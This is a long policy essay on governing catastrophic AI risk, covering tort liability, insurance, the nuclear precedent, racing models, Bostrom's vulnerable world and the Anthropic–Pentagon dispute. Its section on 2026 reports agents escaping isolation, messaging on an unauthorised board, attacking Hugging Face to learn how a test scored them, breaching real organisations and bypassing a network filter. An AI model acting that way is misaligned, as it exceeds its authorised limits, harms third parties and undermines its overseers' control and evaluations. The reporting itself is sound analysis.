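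Shavell considers several remedies besides insurance. Courts could also make shareholders or parent companies pay, which would put more money at stake, though far less than $10 trillion. Prosecutors could threaten managers with prison, which deters them even if the firm is broke. A government could admit only firms with enough assets to cover the harm. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such a rule may shut out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. If the possible harm is $10 trillion, it would shut out every firm, because none has enough assets.

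### Charging for near misses

Weil's main proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is to make developers pay some of the damages for a catastrophe before it happens. He starts with strict liability, which already applies to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he explains that a neighbour who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for resulting injuries even if he was careful. Weil would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm related to a risk too large for anyone to pay for.

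In the example above, the firm bears $1 billion of the $10 billion expected loss, which leaves $9 billion a year unpaid. Suppose smaller accidents with the same cause have a 5% chance of happening each year. Adding $180 billion of punitive damages to the bill for each one would close the gap, because 5% of $180 billion is $9 billion, and a trillion-dollar firm could pay it. But if the smaller accidents had only a 0.5% chance, the damages would have to be $1.8 trillion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. (This is a simplification. Weil's formula would also depend on how far precautions against the small accident reduce the large risk.)

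Weil accepts that his scheme would work badly where developers expect few warning shots, and that it could give companies strong incentives to prevent the warning shots without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. This matters most for biological weapons, because a would-be attacker whose virus fails to grow has every reason to keep quiet about it, whereas an AI agent that breaks into the wrong computer leaves a victim who can complain.

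American courts reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen, so Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. Cristian Trout adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that punitive damages for harm that didn't happen may violate the constitutional right to due process, and that courts' estimates of the hidden risk would vary wildly. A developer facing that much uncertainty might decide to spend money on good lawyers rather than safety research.

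Legal scholars also disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a stopgap until regulators write proper rules. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the basic problem of developers imposing risks on other people. He is right about the problem, but liability works only if small accidents are frequent, the causes of harm can be traced, and the law is changed.

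### Can insurers do the job?

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance before they train or deploy advanced systems. A Berkman Klein Center talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes coverage requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer who thinks the danger is exaggerated would then have to persuade an insurer, who stands to lose money if the developer is wrong.

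Shavell found that compulsory insurance can make firms more careful or less careful. If the insurer can see what precautions a firm takes and sets the premium accordingly, the firm has the right incentives. If the insurer can't see them, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to be careful. Suppose a utility worth $200 million must carry $1 billion of cover. It may skip extra inspections and staff training that its insurer can't observe, whereas an uninsured utility would at least have its own $200 million to lose. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because it feared this effect.

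The more basic difficulty is that the potential harm far exceeds the insurance available. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates that any one firm could buy at most about $20 billion of cover, which is 0.2% of the harm in the example. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so developers currently have little or no cover for catastrophes.

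Trout would require the few frontier AI developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, and would forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of this cover, for a premium of 6 to 10% of the sum insured, but he expects the market to fail for amounts much above $500 million. He therefore wants governments to press developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make the insurance industry pool the risk if they do not.

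Trout's survey of past disasters suggests that insurers cope with dangers they have recognised, even if they are unsure of the odds. Cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers $3 billion. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well. But business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Insurers may therefore manage the AI risks that developers already test for but miss one that nobody has thought of.

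### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but investors feared claims that would exceed their resources. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore capped the industry's liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to it, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the scheme as three layers. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, reactor operators collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government stands behind the rest.

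European governments have a similar arrangement. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that under the Paris Convention, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country concerned at least €500 million and the member states together at least €300 million. So even nuclear power, a much older and better understood technology than frontier AI, never relied on private insurance alone.

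Critics call the liability cap a subsidy. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the first two American layers would cover about $13.5 billion, and taxpayers or victims would bear the other $86.5 billion. Operators don't pay the full price of that protection, so it is a subsidy even if no money changes hands in a normal year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the scheme has earned the government a modest net income. That doesn't show whether the government charged enough, because an insurer that charges too little can still make a profit until a disaster happens.

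In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout answers the critics by arguing that bankruptcy limits what a firm pays even without a cap. A cap set well above what the firm could pay by itself, combined with compulsory insurance, therefore makes more money available to victims than unlimited liability would. The cap is a subsidy compared with an ideal world in which every firm pays for all the harm it does, but the pool is an improvement over a single utility going bankrupt.

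He proposes much the same for AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their customers and suppliers would not be liable, which cuts litigation and lets insurers concentrate their money in one place. The developers' liability would be capped, and they would have to insure against it.

The right cap depends on how rich the firm is. Trout suggests that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make firms only slightly more careful. But a $200 billion cap would reduce the expected loss of the trillion-dollar firm in the example from $1 billion a year to $200 million, making the original problem five times worse. By Trout's reasoning, that firm's cap should be well over $1 trillion, far more than any insurer could cover.

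Besides paying claims, nuclear insurers sent engineers to inspect plants and shared their recommendations with the operators. The operators also formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its own members. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. This is good evidence that private firms can police each other, but they did it under a federal regulator that could have stepped in.

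Price-Anderson was less successful at rewarding care. Trout points out that the government charged each plant for its protection according to its maximum power output, so an operator who ran a safer plant of the same size paid no less. For AI risks too large to insure, he proposes that the government charge a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of its danger. Developers would be among those experts, and they would have a reason to lie.

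To get honest answers, he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts whose answers turn out to be more common than predicted earn a larger payment. An expert does best by answering honestly if most of the others do too. The agency could also leave out a developer's own estimate when calculating that developer's fee.

A fee paid in advance avoids the judgment-proof problem, because it doesn't matter whether the firm or the courts survive the disaster. But honest experts can still be badly wrong about an event that has never happened, and Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. His fee is also very different from the libertarian remedy, since a government agency chooses the disasters, puts a value on them and collects what amounts to a tax.

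### Why competitors cut corners

Trout at first thought AI developers would take too little care mainly because they were judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. He changed his mind in 2025 and now thinks the race for market share matters at least as much. A sudden $20 billion bill would not bankrupt Google or Microsoft, although it might bankrupt a smaller company. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. His figures concern harms that insurers could cover, so they don't show that a firm could pay for a $10 trillion loss.

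The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

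A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and a win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. The cost is a slightly greater chance of disaster, which matters only if the team would have won anyway, and the chance of that is 1/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

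s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Adding teams makes each one less careful, because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own recklessness.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1. At that value, a team gains as much by abandoning all precautions as by rising from the bottom of the capability range to the top.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
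|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if everyone knows both. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. This is a problem for proposals that developers publish their capabilities, although publishing safety methods would not have the same effect.

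These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner and has no customers, courts or regulators. Real developers release many models and can learn from small accidents. A fine for causing a disaster would make the teams more careful, but only if the winner could pay it. Adding teams can also reduce the danger instead of increasing it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need to skimp on safety.

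Defenders of the market can also point out that competition often rewards safety. Trout gives the example of chatbots that invent facts. Customers dislike this, so the company that fixes the problem will win business. But he argues that customers won't pay much more for a lower chance of a rare disaster that mostly hurts other people. As evidence that developers neglect such risks, he cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release.

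### What the developers did in 2026

The most serious failure so far came between 11 and 13 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI traced it to a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scoring them.

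Anthropic, like OpenAI, has lost control of tests. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

These are almost ideal cases for Weil's scheme of punitive damages for near misses. The damage was small enough to pay for, the responsible company was known, and the underlying failure, agents acting outside their limits, could plausibly do far more harm in a more capable model.

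Anthropic's change to its safety policy is better evidence about competition, because it was a deliberate decision. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that a new version of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this is respectable, since a careful company that stops alone may just let a careless one take the lead. But the teams in the racing model reason the same way, and the change weakens the commitment to pause most when competitors are close.

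However, developers did stop work when they saw danger. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI went further and paused the remaining training of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites.

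Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision was probably expensive, as Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only six days before the report. No law required it, and it is hard to explain on a purely cynical view of the industry. But the delay was short, because OpenAI had a newer flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

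The companies also deserve some credit for openness. Anthropic reported its own breaches, and OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack. But Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, and Anthropic disclosed its breaches about three months after the earliest one. Outsiders can't tell how many failures the companies missed or kept to themselves, which is one reason some people want compulsory audits.

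The law has changed little since. In September the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as assessments by internal and external auditors. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that several bills were circulating in Congress, with no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

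The companies did show restraint in 2026, but mostly over a danger that also hurts sales. An agent that ignores its instructions and breaks into other people's computers is a defective product that few businesses would want to buy. But a model that helps a customer design a pathogen has done what the customer wanted, and the victims have no part in the sale. Competition gives a developer much less reason to prevent that harm, and liability gives it too little if the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

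## Must the state have the final say over AI that could be used as a weapon?

If neither lawsuits nor customers will stop a developer from selling help with a pathogen, someone else has to be able to, and the state is the obvious candidate. There are two main arguments for giving it the final say. One is that a technology may let so many people commit mass killings that only much more powerful policing could prevent them. The other is that a private company may become too strong for any government to control. These arguments don't justify the same powers, because the first is about how many people have the technology and the second is about who has it.

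### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck. If somebody does, they cannot put it back, because people cannot un-invent things.

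Nuclear weapons are what Bostrom calls a grey ball, a technology that does harm but does not by default destroy civilization, because they are hard to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A ban on nuclear research would not have kept this secret for long, since physicists in other countries would have discovered it too. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed.

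His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

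- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit a crime that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Most are at least partly self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

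Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. He distinguishes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | Bostrom's example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause devastation |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors, usually states, can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it |
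| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the total is devastating |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set it off by accident (here, a physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter") |

The danger in Type 1 depends on both how easy the weapon is to use and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because only one team has to succeed.

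### Why he arrives at surveillance

Bostrom considers four possible responses and finds two of them weak. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, much as Buterin wants, makes more sense, but it may only delay the danger if protection is far harder to develop than the weapon.

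Changing people's motives wouldn't help much against a Type 1 danger either. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future weapon, so Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Suppose the number lies between one and 10,000, a range of four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which lowers the risk by about 7.5 percentage points. Bostrom himself suggests a reduction of 5 or 10%.

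That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom defines preventive policing as a state's ability to catch anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, including people whom no punishment would deter. His example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output.

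But domestic policing does not stop states from attacking each other, and a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could let a pandemic start there. Bostrom therefore adds an authority that could forbid states to use a black-ball technology, inspect them, and make reluctant ones police their own people. On his argument, a superpower dominant enough to impose these measures in an emergency would also suffice.

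Bostrom grants that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a bad ideology captured a world government, its rule might be permanent. Waiting until the danger is obvious would avoid some of these problems, but the system would take years to build and there might be only days or hours of warning. Bostrom considers building it early and leaving it mostly unused, but concedes that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use.

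He never weighs the danger of tyranny against the danger of devastation. He concludes only that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that this reason is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable. People who cite him as showing that the world needs a panopticon claim more than he does.

The argument supports even less when applied to present AI models. The threshold for a black ball, 15 per cent of the world's population, is about 1.2 billion people, so a model could easily pass California's far lower legal threshold for catastrophic risk without coming close to that figure.

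Bostrom also thinks it may be prudent to begin with partial measures. For example, the state could have a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a machine that synthesises it. Developers of closed AI models already work in a similar way. These providers could be private companies, as long as the state could inspect and stop them. Public ownership might even increase a Type 2a danger, which comes mainly from states.

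### The monopoly of force

The second argument does concern who holds the technology. A state claims to be the only body that may use or authorise violence in its territory. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that no state can give up this claim and survive. If a private militia could defeat the army, the government could no longer make laws or protect anyone. This is why an American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun, let alone a nuclear bomb. The US military could not stop the owner of one nuclear bomb from destroying a city, even though he could not defeat the military itself.

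Many people in the AI industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon. Smith concludes that a company demanding full control of it is in effect demanding private nuclear weapons. He argues that if one company controlled a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, its chief executive would rule the world even if he didn't want to. The chief executives would be warlords if several companies had this control. Smith thinks companies can only overthrow the state or submit to it, and he recommends submitting.

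This argument holds even if the developer is careful and well-meaning, because a chief executive with a force that nobody can defeat is still a ruler whom the public didn't choose. Followers of Nozick can accept it too, since even his minimal state has a monopoly on force. But it applies only to a company that could defeat the state, or at least hold a city hostage.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

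The argument got its first serious test in 2026, when Anthropic fell out with the US Department of War (the Defense Department's current name for itself). Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California heard one of the two resulting cases, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the defence department had a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see what the department did with the model. The department had no complaint about the terms at that time. While they were in force, it gave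 Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

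Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, saying that the threats contradicted each other because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as indispensable.

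On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from its cloud computing, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have military contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that evening. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, but did not invoke the Defense Production Act.

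### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Main question | Did the department have real grounds to fear sabotage? | Could Anthropic's limits compromise military operations? |
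| Was it retaliation? | Yes, for criticising the government | No |
| Skipped procedures | Harmful error | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin was reviewing the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the formal designation. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after two of these three actions. The department first argued that Anthropic might have backdoor access to its models, but then backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company so hostile in the press to keep its models sound.

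A military customer does have to trust an AI developer, because nobody can read a model's weights and confirm that its maker has left no unwelcome behaviour in them. But the department's conduct made its fear hard to believe. Days before the ban, Hegseth had proposed to declare Anthropic essential, and just afterwards the department was still negotiating a contract and told the company "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by making an example of a critic, that it had denied Anthropic due process, and that the company did not fit § 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk.

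The D.C. Circuit looked only at the designation under the other law, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" what the government buys. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a company that openly limits how soldiers may use its product can be a risk, whatever its motives.

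The court was also more willing to defer to the military. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage the department's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

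Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. This is one party's description of the ruling, but the worry is reasonable, because most suppliers arrange or control what they sell in some way. On 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two limits in the court record.

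The rulings conflict more in their reasoning than in their practical effect. The department may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but under Lin's ruling it may not order everyone who does business with the military to shun Anthropic. Neither court had to decide whether the government could force a developer to remove its limits, so we learn less from the dispute about the state's power to command a company than about its power to exclude one.

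### What states will do and what they may do

The most influential defence of the government's position came from the technology analyst Ben Thompson. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* he begins with international law, which he calls fake because nobody has the power to enforce it. He argues that relations between states depend on force and that nuclear weapons change who has it, which is why the United States could bomb Iran but can't bomb nuclear-armed North Korea.

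Thompson then cites Amodei's January remark that selling advanced AI chips to China is "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy it. If AI is that powerful, Thompson thinks either Anthropic will leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

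Thompson may well be right about what governments will do, but that doesn't justify their doing it. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) reports that he later called his argument descriptive and said he was not endorsing the department's conduct. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) objects that Thompson's article slides from describing what powerful governments do into telling people to accept it. Thompson does write that "might still makes right" and calls Anthropic's stance "misaligned with reality", which sounds like more than a prediction.

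Thompson's argument is also harder to apply to domestic politics. He thinks international law is fake because it has no enforcer, but American law has one. Unlike North Korea, a company can sue the Pentagon and win an order that officials have to obey. Saying that the state must have the final say also doesn't settle which part of the state should have it. In this dispute, the president and Hegseth imposed the penalties, one court struck down much of what they did, and another upheld part of it.

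The forecast hasn't come true so far either. Anthropic kept its two limits and still went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Thompson could fairly answer that he was describing a future in which AI rivals the military, and that he said current models obviously don't. But in that case his argument does little to justify the penalties the government imposed in February on a company with current models.

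Wiblin doubts this fear motivated the government at all. Officials who believed companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would presumably look at the whole industry, worry about designs leaking to China, and ask Congress for new powers. Instead, the government punished one company, Anthropic, and signed a contract with its rival OpenAI. Wiblin adds that the government accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

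### The army and its suppliers

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, makes a more principled case. In a post that Thompson quotes, he asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He points out that limits which sound simple are rarely simple to apply. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, somebody has to decide whether protecting an asset during an attack counts as defence, and whether positioning a carrier group off a hostile coast does. Giving the supplier a say in those decisions would give it influence over how the country fights.

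One episode shows why officials might have worried about this. After American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, through which the military used Claude. The executive took the conversation as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon, according to a Semafor article that Thompson quotes. Anthropic denied objecting to the raid.

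Amodei answers the general point in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, saying that the two exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The distinction works fairly well for mass surveillance of Americans, which a government either adopts as a policy or doesn't. It works less well for autonomous weapons, because Luckey's borderline cases would come up during operations.

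Dean Ball, a technology policy writer who joined a legal brief for Anthropic, agrees with part of this. In passages Smith quotes, he writes that Anthropic's limits feel more like policy than technical constraints, and that the military probably shouldn't agree to such terms. But the Biden and Trump administrations both agreed to them. Ball thinks the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why. By threatening to ruin the company instead, he argues, the government is telling every investor that private property lasts only until the government wants it for national security.

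Lin had made a similar point in March, when she temporarily blocked the government's measures. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

Luckey's principle justifies cancelling the contract but not much more. An elected government has to be free to decide what its army does, so it must be able to reject suppliers whose terms would limit those decisions. But that doesn't mean every supplier must sell on the government's terms. Wiblin observes that the freedom to refuse work you think is wrong is part of what separates a democracy from China or North Korea.

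This reply is weaker when there is only one good supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors, but he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the military reportedly used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. If a country needed one company's model to survive a war, the company's refusal would come close to a veto over national defence. Forcing the company to supply the model is easiest to defend in that situation. A government that used a law like the Defense Production Act would at least be using a power the legislature had granted, and would have to argue openly that it needed the product.

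Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to favour letting AI companies restrict military use as to favour letting the military use AI however it wants. This is awkward for anyone who criticises Anthropic on democratic grounds, but it doesn't settle much, because voters elect representatives to make such decisions and don't elect company executives, even those whose limits are popular.

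Thompson's better suggestion is that Congress should pass new surveillance laws. Allowing "all lawful uses" is reassuring only if the law already forbids the worst ones, and he shares the concern that AI makes surveillance much easier than legislators expected. Where the law doesn't forbid a harmful use, a company's refusal can prevent it for a while, but the company might change its mind or lose the contract to a competitor with looser terms.

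Bostrom's panopticon would depend on AI that watches a whole population, which Anthropic's terms rule out. A supplier's power to refuse is a crude version of the independent approval he wanted for such a system, but it could also be an obstacle if the system ever became necessary.

### "As powerful as nuclear weapons"

Smith and Thompson both base their arguments on what AI may become. In February 2026 Anthropic was far from being an independent power like North Korea. It was a contractor that could not see how its customer used the product, and it rented computing power from firms that themselves worked for the military.

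However, a government can't sensibly wait until a company is able to defeat it, because by then it would be too late. This is the strongest reason for the state to step in early, and it resembles Bostrom's point about building safeguards before the danger arrives. But to step in early, a government needs to know what developers have built and have the legal authority to stop them. Crippling one developer over two contract terms provides neither, and the state can have that authority without owning the models.

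A government also doesn't have to treat the two technologies alike just because they are equally powerful. Smith himself compares AI agents to cars, which can kill a crowd but which the public may own because a ban would wreck the economy. His worry about agents is of Type 1. He imagines an angry teenager who gets around a model's safeguards, has it design a lethal virus, and orders a sample from a laboratory. Putting Anthropic under the Pentagon's command would not stop the teenager unless the government also restricted what the public could use.

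Thompson's position shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. He would rather the US government held this power than Amodei did, but he also favours open-weight models, because he thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI. If models really were like nuclear bombs, publishing the weights would give a bomb to anyone with enough computing power. Thompson can reply that the nuclear comparison is Amodei's, not his, but then his argument for state control works only for people who accept the comparison.

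Some critics say safety advocates gave the government its argument for control. The advocates spent years warning that AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons and asking for public oversight, then protested when the government tried to take charge. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked them for switching sides. In November, a Trump-aligned think tank backed the Pentagon in court by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

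Wiblin, who has called for more oversight, answers the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that people can want the state to have a power without approving every use of it. Someone may want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes.

Amodei's comparison, moreover, was part of an argument against selling chips to China. That argument supports limiting who has the technology, but not state control of it. To argue for state control, Thompson had to add the premise that no state will tolerate a private holder. Still, a chief executive who compares his industry's products to nuclear weapons should expect officials to ask why private companies have them. Amodei does have a consistent answer. He has called for regulation of all American frontier developers, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security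 risk branding* notes, while the Trump administration has preferred a pro-growth approach. A company can ask for binding rules on its whole industry, including itself, and still refuse to sell its model for a use it thinks is wrong.

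## Would government ownership make advanced AI safer?

A government can license, inspect or stop an AI company without owning any of it, so public ownership needs another justification. Supporters claim it would bring better security, less haste and a developer that answers to voters instead of shareholders. Opponents fear it would give the most powerful technology in the country to people who already command the army. "Nationalisation" can mean anything from buying a small block of shares to running a secret national laboratory, though both sides often speak of it as one policy.

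### From a small stake to a national project

The table shows how much of each power the state would gain.

| | Owning the system | Deciding whether to build it | Deciding who gets access | Deciding what they use it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | In part | Only if the shares carry enough votes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Contracts and orders | No | Sometimes | In part | Mostly for the state's own use |
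| Public-private partnership | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Single government project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

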